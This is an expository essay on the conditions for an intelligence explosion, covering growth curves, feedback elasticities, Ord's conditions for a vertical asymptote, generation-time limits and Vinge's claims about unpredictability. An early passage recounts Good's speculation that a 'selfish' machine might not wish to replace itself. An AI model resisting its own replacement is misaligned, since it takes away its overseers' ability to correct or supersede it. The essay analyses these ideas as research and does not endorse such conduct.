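# Conditions for an intelligence explosion, and whether takeoff would be vertical and unpredictable

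## What "vertical" and "unpredictable" mean

An intelligence explosion is a rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up because AI does some of the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it can happen, what it would require and how fast it would be. Much of the debate is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Some writers expect takeoff to be vertical and some expect it to be unpredictable, and it is easy to confuse the two claims. Each word also has at least three meanings, so a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

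### Good's argument

Good's argument, which the quotation archive organism.earth reproduces, starts with a hypothetical ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, a step Good did not spell out but implied with the word "explosion". He concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

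The argument rests on a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI does the next round of research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though "self" is a little misleading because no program has to rewrite itself. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a succession of separate machines. Engineers would build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more on one with that of a human baby. They would educate the second machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much more economical successor. In case the machine was selfish and did not wish to replace itself with a better one, Good proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The generation time is the time from one improvement to the next one that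 builds on it.

Whether the loop leads to an explosion is a question about necessary and sufficient conditions. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it is not sufficient, because a car with a full tank and a dead battery won't start. Good treated building the machine as sufficient when he claimed that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Many people have questioned that claim, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in 2013.

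In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of economic models of the loop, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion may not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. A machine that designs better machines could then spend longer on each generation than on the one before. An editor of the 1962 volume raised a similar worry in a bracketed note to Good's essay, suggesting that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time to solve them. Good granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

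An intelligence explosion may also not require an ultraintelligent machine. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, human researchers and AI systems improve algorithms side by side, so the feedback loop already operates while people still do much of the work. The important factor in that model is how much each gain in capability adds to the next. The introductory site AISafety.info adds that a sudden takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, since ordinary work by human researchers might produce a large enough leap.

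### Shapes of growth

The words "fast" and "accelerating" cover several different curves, which are easiest to tell apart by how long each doubling takes. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 10 today and reaches 20 in five years. The table gives the year in which the index would reach each higher level under four kinds of growth.

| Kind of growth | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
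| Linear | 5 | 15 | 35 | 75 |
| Exponential | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Super-exponential, no asymptote | 5 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| Super-exponential, asymptote at year 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.4 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth doubles at a fixed interval, like savings at a fixed interest rate. Under super-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve eventually overtakes every exponential.

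The last two rows differ in how quickly the doubling times shrink. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25). These times never add up to more than ten years, so by year 10 the index exceeds every finite level. In the row above, the doublings take 5 years, then 5/2, then 5/3, and so on. These times add up without limit, so the index eventually passes every level but is still finite at every date. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary, quotes the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones on the same distinction. They call it a "Type I" growth explosion when growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and "Type II" when output becomes infinite in finite time.

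The difference between the two types matters less in practice than it might seem. Even on the curve without an asymptote, the twentieth doubling comes at about year 18 and takes three months, and by then the index is above ten million.

Economists describe what produces these shapes using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. On the bottom curve, the index climbs at a speed proportional to its square, so an index 1% higher climbs about 2% faster (1.01² = 1.0201). The elasticity of speed with respect to level is therefore 2 on that curve, 1 on the exponential curve, and 0 on the straight line, which climbs at the same speed at every level.

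Feedback loops usually have several links, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.5%, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

### Three senses of "vertical"

In the strict mathematical sense, growth is vertical if its curve has a vertical asymptote, or finite-time singularity. This is a date by which the modelled quantity exceeds every finite level, as in the bottom row of the table. An exponential curve has no such date. It can look vertical on a chart, but where it looks steep depends on the scale and the length of the time axis.

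A model can go to infinity at a particular date without the real quantity doing so. For example, in the simplest model of a coin spinning down on a table, the frequency of its rattle becomes infinite at a definite moment, but a real coin rattles faster and faster and then stops. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, wrote in 1998 that he did not mean that anything would become infinite. He thought this implication was the word's greatest weakness.

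A second meaning is a discontinuity, or jump, to a level far above what the earlier trend would have given at that date. The size of a jump therefore depends on which trend the past is assumed to have followed. If the index jumped overnight from 20 to 40 in year 5, all four curves would fit the record up to that day, but the index would be two and a half years ahead of either super-exponential curve, five years ahead of the exponential and ten years ahead of the straight line.

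In the remaining sense, progress outpaces response, going so fast that people cannot observe it, decide and act in time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* addresses this problem when it argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Such progress need not be infinite or even abrupt, but a legislature that takes five years to pass a law would face as much change in that time as fifty years brought at the earlier pace.

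Any one of these can hold without the other two. In the bottom row of the table, suppose that people need a safeguard in place before the index reaches 160. They start work when it passes 80, and the work takes six months.

On the curve as it stands, there is an asymptote at year 10 and no jump anywhere, since every value lies on the trend. The index takes seven and a half months to go from 80 to 160, so the safeguard is ready with six weeks to spare. (The next doubling takes less than four months. On a curve that really ran all the way to its asymptote, any response of fixed length would sooner or later come too late, unless the response itself stopped the climb.)

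In another case, the index follows the same curve up to year 5, jumps overnight from 20 to 40, and then gains four points a year. This path has a jump but no asymptote, and the safeguard's builders have twenty years. In the last case, the index doubles every three months from the start. This growth is exponential and never departs from its trend, and the safeguard comes three months late.

Common terms in the field blur these differences. AISafety.info's glossary defines a "hard takeoff" as one that happens "quickly and suddenly instead of gradually", which combines speed with discontinuity. It then distinguishes fast from discontinuous takeoff and notes that a continuous takeoff can eventually become very fast.

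### Rival definitions

"Intelligence explosion" has no settled definition, and the competing definitions differ on these points. Cunningham and colleagues use the term to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is a vertical asymptote. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, defined it as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-comparable AI to systems far beyond the capabilities of humanity as a whole. Their definition specifies an outcome and a speed, but not the shape of the curve. In a 1962 endnote, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, which requires only a break with the historical record.

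Economists who write about "explosive growth" or an economic "singularity" often simply choose a threshold growth rate. Cunningham quotes Nordhaus, who sets it at 20% a year, and Davidson, who sets it at 30%. At those rates, an economy doubles every 3.8 and 2.6 years respectively. Either rate would be extraordinary by historical standards, but growth would still only be exponential if the rate then held steady.

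The narrow definition makes an intelligence explosion vertical by definition, so it settles the question of shape before anyone has looked at the evidence. The wide definition, which counts any rise that speeds up because AI improves AI, is better here because it leaves that question open. The narrow sense can be called a "vertical asymptote" instead.

"Recursive self-improvement" is defined even less consistently. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that people agree only that the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people apply it to any such feedback, some only to feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and others only to AI development that runs without people. So two observers can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement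 has begun there. In June 2026 Favaro and Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, used the strictest meaning, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote, "We are not there yet". In the same month, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories speeds up at a compounding rate.

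Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their models and instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This happens in their models when the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to the level already reached, summed over all the feedback loops, is above one. The acceleration can be temporary, because elasticities change as inputs run short. They call acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt.

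### Three senses of "unpredictable"

A forecast can be wrong about the onset of takeoff, its path or its aftermath. These errors are largely independent, and evidence that would help with one is often useless for another.

The onset is the date at which takeoff starts. A forecaster gets it wrong by misjudging when AI will become good enough at AI research for the loop to matter. The early record is poor. In 1962 Good offered 1978 as his guess, "for what it is worth". In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) stood by that range. Good's missed dates don't affect his argument about what happens once the machine exists.

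The path is how fast and how far takeoff goes. Someone who knew the exact starting date could still get this wrong by misjudging how strongly each improvement contributes to the next, how long a generation takes, or where the ceiling is. The table of growth shapes shows how this can happen even with perfect measurements. Its two super-exponential curves both reach 20 in the same year and 40 in the same later year. A forecaster who had recorded only those two doublings could not tell whether growth would run to infinity in year 10 or never do so.

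The aftermath is what the resulting systems do and what the world is like with them in it. A forecaster could get the whole capability curve right and still be unable to predict the aftermath, because a capability score on a given date doesn't show how a system will use its capability. Good expected machines to design all the later machines, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge's claim is also about the aftermath. He wrote in his 1998 summary that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

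Whether a takeoff would be unpredictable depends a good deal on how detailed the forecast has to be. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky illustrated unpredictability with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that you would have to play at its level to know where it would move. Although this is true of individual moves, a much weaker player could still have made money betting on the result.

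People who use the same terms can agree about one of these senses and disagree about another. Vinge thought the run-up to the singularity was easier to study than the world after it, and said in 2010 that nothing more had been learned about that world. The economist Robin Hanson, one of his critics, accepted that it may be very hard to picture what our descendants will build over a billion years, but he disputed the timing. Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept could happen over a billion, and Hanson wanted an argument for that speed. Their exchange began with whether the aftermath was knowable, but by the end they were disputing the path to it.

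### Whether the two go together

In that 1998 exchange, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also treated speed as a separate claim, which he called "Verticality". Vinge replied that to him it was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separated the ideas further, into three schools. One expects technology to follow smooth curves, typically exponential, and so expects to predict when new technologies will arrive. Another holds that nobody can predict the future once smarter-than-human minds exist. A third expects a chain reaction in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these claims support one another but the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling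 of transistor counts, through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts both of the other schools.

Outside AI, at least, something can easily be vertical or unpredictable without being both. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell listed cases that are both, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes several, such as the rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside, and the little spark that kindles a great forest. At such a point, an imperceptible deviation determines which of two valleys one descends into, and prediction, Maxwell wrote, "becomes impossible". The other three combinations of the two properties are just as familiar. In the table, "vertical" means abrupt, or too quick to respond to once it has begun.

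| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | A factory chimney brought down with timed charges: it falls in seconds, at an hour the engineers chose | Maxwell's spark: the forest stands for centuries and burns in days, and nobody can name the day |
| Not vertical | Savings at a fixed rate of interest | A river wandering over its flood plain: it shifts a few metres a year, and nobody can say where it will run in five centuries |

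Neither property logically requires the other, since the chimney's fall is vertical but predictable and the river is unpredictable without being vertical. The chimney is predictable because engineers placed the charges and understand how the structure will fail. The forest is unpredictable because the outcome depends on a spark too small to notice in advance. AI that improves AI has its own mechanism, which might link the two properties even though logic does not. The question is whether a takeoff that is vertical in any of the three senses would have to be unpredictable in its onset, path or aftermath, and whether a takeoff that nobody could foresee would have to be vertical.

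## What the mathematics requires for growth to become vertical

Of the three senses of "vertical", only the vertical asymptote has exact mathematical conditions. Work on them usually starts from an equation for how fast AI capability rises:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of capability, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A.

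The shape of growth depends on r. When r is below 0, progress slows as capability rises, and when r is 0, progress is steady. Between 0 and 1, progress speeds up but remains slower than exponential; r = 1/2, for example, gives quadratic growth. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1. Above 1, the curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote.

An exponent even slightly above 1 is enough to make growth vertical. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves the equation with k and the starting level both set to 1, and shows that an exponent of (n+1)/n puts the asymptote at time n. The level therefore becomes infinite at time 1 with an exponent of 2, at time 10 with an exponent of 1.1, and at time 100 with an exponent of 1.01.

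Like Vinge, people who use this equation don't generally expect anything to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the fullest recent treatment of the mathematics, Ord (2026) compares using the equation to using exponentials in biology. An exponential describes a population's early growth well, even though crowding eventually bends the curve into an S. A hyperbola could likewise describe part of an intelligence explosion. Even if it fit only briefly, it might cover an enormous range of capability, because so much of the rise happens in that time.

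### Where the exponent comes from

The usual argument for an r above 1 adapts a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the stock of technology. In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work the software does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

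The other two symbols describe ways research gets harder. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so λ (lambda) is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only 41%. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and β (beta), which is above zero, measures how quickly this happens.

With a fixed number of researchers, this model cannot sustain even exponential growth, because the exponent on A is below 1. Jones's explanation for the exponential growth of technology was that the number of researchers had also grown exponentially. AI changes the picture because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If C is the computing power devoted to AI research, and AI does all the work, then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

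dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the original power law with r = 1 + λ − β. The model has an asymptote whenever λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2, and doubling efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2.3. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, then r is 0.8, doubling efficiency multiplies the pace by only 1.7, and there is no asymptote. Empirical estimates disagree on whether λ is greater than β in real AI research.

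Ord points out that in this model the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so "labour explosion" would be a better name than "intelligence explosion". The model may still be useful as a lower bound, since AI could also put some effort into becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. However, the derivation is optimistic in assuming that AI can already do every part of the research.

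### Beyond power laws

Modelling the growth rate as a power of A is convenient, but nothing about AI research requires it. Ord therefore uses an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and looks for the property of f that produces a vertical asymptote.

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the total length of the climb:

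t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

An asymptote exists if f is positive at every level from A₀ upward, so that progress never stalls, and this integral is finite. Ord calls the second requirement the blow-up condition.

The integral is easier to understand in terms of doublings. At level A, one doubling takes a time roughly proportional to A/f(A). If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the bottom row of the earlier table of growth shapes, so the integral is finite. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same time, so the integral is infinite.

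The function f(A) = A log A lies between these. The logarithm rises by the same amount with each doubling of A, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That table's third row shows this pattern, which has no asymptote.

The exact solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t). This is double-exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date. From a starting level of 10, A reaches about 520 at time 1, about 25 million at time 2 and more than 10²⁰ at time 3.

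Even unending acceleration is therefore not enough to produce an asymptote. When f(A) = A log A, the elasticity of the pace with respect to the level is 1 + 1/log A. This is above 1 at every level, so it meets the condition Cunningham and colleagues give for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress would speed up forever with all outside inputs held fixed, but it would never become vertical in the strict sense.

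| Pace of improvement, f(A) | Resulting growth | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Linear | No |
| √A | Quadratic | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Double-exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | Hyperbola | Yes |
| e^A | Slower than any hyperbola until the last moment | Yes |

A very small change to the equation can make growth vertical. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple-exponential growth, which still has no vertical asymptote, but raising log(log A) to any power above 1 creates one.

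Ord suggests one way real research progress could be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises with log A because researchers learn a little from one another's work, the pace of progress is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same formula, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that the range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote is narrow, and that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push progress out of it. So in models with continuous feedback, growth that stays super-exponential will usually have an asymptote.

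### Bounds in place of exact equations

Nobody knows the true f(A), so theorems that need only a rough idea of it would be useful. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives such theorems, which compare actual progress with a simpler curve.

One theorem gives a sufficient condition for a vertical asymptote, which is that above some level of capability A, progress is always at least as fast as a × A^p, where a is a positive constant and p is a fixed number greater than 1. Capability then stays at or above a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in finite time, so it must reach infinity no later than the curve does.

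Another theorem gives a sufficient condition for growth to have no vertical asymptote. It assumes that A never grows faster than a(t) × φ(A), where a(t) is a multiplier that can stand for resources and stays bounded over any finite period. It also assumes that the integral of 1/φ(A) diverges as A goes to infinity, which is true for φ(A) = A but not for φ(A) = A². Under these assumptions, A would take infinitely long to reach infinity, so it remains finite at every date.

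The theorem that guarantees an asymptote holds if capability starts at or above the level at which the lower bound takes effect. As printed, it wrongly covers lower starting levels too, although nothing in its assumptions prevents progress from stalling before capability reaches that threshold. For those lower starting levels, the formula for the latest possible date of the asymptote also gives a negative number.

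There is a gap between the theorems as well. If the pace is A (log A)², it eventually falls below every power of A greater than 1, so the guarantee of an asymptote does not apply. The integral is finite, so the guarantee against one does not apply either. (Ord's condition covers this case and gives an asymptote.)

Jafari and colleagues also try to derive a limit from physics. Power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth all restrict how much information a data centre can process per second. By Landauer's principle, for example, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a power limit implies a limit on erasures. The theorem also depends on an assumption about algorithms, because a fixed power supply rules out an asymptote only if the capability added by each unit of processing rises slowly enough as capability grows. If the amount added rose in proportion to the square of existing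 capability, the model would still reach infinity on a fixed power supply.

Their proposed scale for capability also fits poorly with the theorems. It scores a system by how close its errors come to the lowest achievable level on a set of benchmarks. If those lowest levels are right, the scale has a maximum, so capability measured on it cannot go to infinity.

### Loops that take time

In all these equations, an improvement speeds up research the moment it occurs. Jafari and colleagues start from a model with separate updates and get their continuous equation by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. But researchers have to train, test and deploy a new AI system before it can help them build the next one. Ord argues that this delay greatly changes the conditions for an asymptote.

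Delays in a feedback loop do not always matter. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go around the loop. The volume rises in steps, but they are so short that a continuous equation describes the growth well enough. The same approximation may not work for AI development, where loops can take months or years.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year. It reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that the gain of A² arrives only at the end of each year. A is then 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six years, about ten trillion. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there is no vertical asymptote, because by any date A has taken only a finite number of finite steps. For the same reason, no function f, however steep, produces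 an asymptote if the generation time is constant or has a minimum above zero.

An earlier forum post, *Why AI may not foom*, made a related point about the popular comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction. The comparison focuses on the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The post objected that this focus gives little insight into how quickly an AI would improve itself, because the speed of a chain reaction also depends on the time between generations.

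Ord makes the role of generation time precise with a theorem. Suppose capability rises in steps, and each step has its own generation time and its own gain. Capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to infinity.

Ord names the condition on times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The condition on gains is called boundlessness.

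Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many loops take place. Together, the conditions are also sufficient. Because the gains add up to infinity, some finite number of loops will carry capability past any given level, and because the generation times add up to a finite total, those loops all finish before that total time runs out. Capability therefore passes every finite level before a fixed date.

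Ord uses two examples to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one, the loops take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each loop multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth loop, a little over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. Yet there is no vertical asymptote, because the loop times add up to infinity.

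In the other, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter (7% at the thousandth loop). The nth loop adds only 1/n to capability, so the gains keep shrinking. But the loop times have a finite sum and the gains do not, so capability reaches infinity after about a hundred years.

Anyone living through these two explosions would surely call the one without an asymptote the more vertical.

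### Objections to the discrete model

A possible objection is that AI research does not come in clear generations, because laboratories improve chips, training methods and tools at the same time. Ord accepts this of some loops, and gives an alternative in which capability rises smoothly but the pace depends on capability some time earlier.

The outcome is the same if that delay is fixed. If the delay is one month, the pace of progress throughout the coming month depends on levels of capability already reached. Those levels are finite, so capability will still be finite a month from now, and the same argument applies to each month after that. It also applies to overlapping loops, as long as all of them have some minimum delay. An asymptote again requires the delay to shrink to zero fast enough.

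A harder objection is that some loops take almost no time. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. If enough progress came from loops like this, the continuous equations would be a good approximation after all.

Ord answers that the fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold might make some gains, but they would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about how AI works and does not follow from the theorem. The mathematics allows a fast loop to run away if its gains never run out and it keeps getting faster.

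Using a discrete model may also make less difference early in an explosion. If each loop adds only a few percent, the discrete and continuous models will stay close for a long time. They diverge near the supposed asymptote, where the continuous model would need improvements to build on one another faster than the loop can run.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Generation times could fall quickly if the researchers ran on the machines they were improving. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled this in 1985, and Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computing speeds double every two years while people do the research, and AI then takes it over. After one doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

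In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. The model starts when AI systems can do as much research as human computer scientists. From then on, efficiency improves at a rate proportional to the size of the research community, which grows as people spend money on more machines.

The date of the infinity depended on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much research capacity as the entire human community, the infinity came after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it took about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He noted that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and thought the weakest assumption was that computing costs would keep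 falling exponentially. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within those eleven years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reached a similar result from different assumptions. In his model, each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. While people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. Once computers take over this work, they add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed then grows at a rate proportional to its square, so r is 2 and there is a vertical asymptote.

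If human researchers would have taken two years per doubling, the continuous model reaches infinity after 2.9 years and the stepwise model after four, because in the continuous model the AI researchers become faster throughout each doubling and not only at the end of it. The stepwise model still has an asymptote because its generation time falls to zero quickly enough.

Growth could become vertical without machines doubling in speed each generation. According to Ord, Moravec found that an asymptote appears if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. The border lies just above n log n, in the same narrow region as before.

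The weak point of these models is the assumption that research speeds up in proportion to computer speed. The forum post *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines engineers at the chip maker Intel working with computers from 1998, and argues that it would be "way off base" to expect chip progress to fall back to its 1998 pace. Human engineers think at the same speed whatever computers they use, so this thought experiment does not refute a model in which the engineers themselves run on the chips. But even very fast AI engineers would have to wait for factories to make each new chip, and faster design does not by itself speed up the factories.

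Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. By year 4, when the original model reaches infinity, six doublings are complete and computing speed has risen 64-fold. By year 5 it has risen about 260,000-fold, and by year 6 about a billionfold. From the sixth doubling on, growth is exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year, and has no vertical asymptote.

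The length of the minimum matters more here than its existence. If no doubling could take less than a year, speed would have risen only 16-fold by year 5. Any minimum generation time would rule out an asymptote, but it would also have to be fairly long to show that progress would be manageable.

### Acceleration followed by a plateau

Ord thinks generation times very likely have a floor. The loops in AI development range from seconds, for redesigning a scaffold, to months, for improving a model's main training run, to perhaps decades, for designing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips. AI could shorten many of these loops by a large factor, but each would probably reach a minimum length. Even a system that kept finding ways to train its successor faster would eventually have no training time left to cut.

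If so, an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a roughly constant interval.
2. **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work and the generation time falls. Growth is super-exponential, and an equation with an asymptote may fit it well for a while.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The generation time reaches its floor. Capability keeps doubling at a constant interval, which is now much shorter.
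4. **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until the curve levels off.

In the example where generation time cannot fall below one month, growth accelerates for just under four years and then becomes a steady exponential at machine speed. This assumes that each loop multiplies capability by the same factor. If each loop added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would still be super-exponential after the generation time stopped falling, but it would have no vertical asymptote.

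The simplest model of the plateau is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth slows noticeably only once A is a sizeable fraction of K, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from the earlier part of the curve.

The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence itself. Capability could level off because silicon chips or neural networks have reached their limits, even if a different technology could do better. It could also level off because the training data lack information that some skills require. An explosion could therefore end with AI that is very capable in some areas and much less so in others.

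The middle phases may still be unsafe, because progress can outpace people's ability to respond without approaching a vertical asymptote. Ord thinks even a steady tenfold speed-up of research could be dangerous.

### What measurements can settle

Whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends on its whole course out to infinity. Even perfect measurements of f(A) up to today's level could not settle the question. The time taken to reach that level is finite under every theory, so whether the full integral is finite depends only on levels nobody has reached. If f flattens out above today's level, there will be no asymptote, and if it steepens enough, there will be one. The same goes for generation times. The first thousand have a finite sum whatever happens next, so they cannot determine whether the whole series does.

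Measurements over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out a vertical asymptote without an assumption about how the pattern continues. If an index of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would not show it was heading for infinity. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the index would follow a curve close to e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date.

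Measuring the elasticity has the same problem. At a level of one million, the elasticity of f(A) = A log A is 1.07, and that of f(A) = A (log A)² is 1.14. Only the second function leads to an asymptote, but measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to tell such values apart. An elasticity below 1 today would not rule out an asymptote either, because the elasticity might rise later.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating this elasticity from records of computing power, energy use and benchmark scores, and they describe the result as a falsifiable test. It could count as evidence, but their theorems require the bounds to hold at every sufficiently high level, so any conclusion about an asymptote depends on extrapolating the records. The philosopher David Thorstad raised a similar objection to David Chalmers's argument for a singularity. As Harris explains in a summary of Thorstad's paper,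 Chalmers supported a claim about improvement at all levels of intelligence with evidence about improvement near one level.

Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an asymptote and a value below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also consider how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

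Less ambitious forecasts, such as how long capability will take to rise a thousandfold, do not require knowing what happens at infinity. That time depends only on f over the thousandfold range and on the generation times of the loops that fall within it, though forecasters may still get those wrong.

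## The view that takeoff will be abrupt and cannot be foreseen

The best-known arguments for an abrupt takeoff start from the idea that existing trends in AI progress may be a poor guide once AI does the designing, because people produced those trends. Forecasts are usually based on the assumption that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it. Writers who argue for an abrupt takeoff differ considerably on how abrupt it would be and on what exactly nobody could foresee.

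### Vinge's barrier to prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He described four possible routes: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge's argument about speed starts with animals, which can adapt to new problems but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine "what ifs", and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. They could also create still more intelligent machines on a still shorter time scale. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive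 in the next century.

The claim about prediction depends less on speed than on the kind of mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent one running very fast. A "strongly" superhuman mind is better in some deeper way. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. If strongly superhuman minds are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond dogs', thinking for longer won't tell us what they will do. He therefore described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had run into the problem first. They could once place unknowable futures millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future that was close.

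Greater minds thus cause both the speed and the unpredictability, and neither is derived from the other. The speed makes the unpredictability worse because it leaves no time to learn. Vinge had "only analogies" for the state of the world a month or two, or a day or two, after the event.

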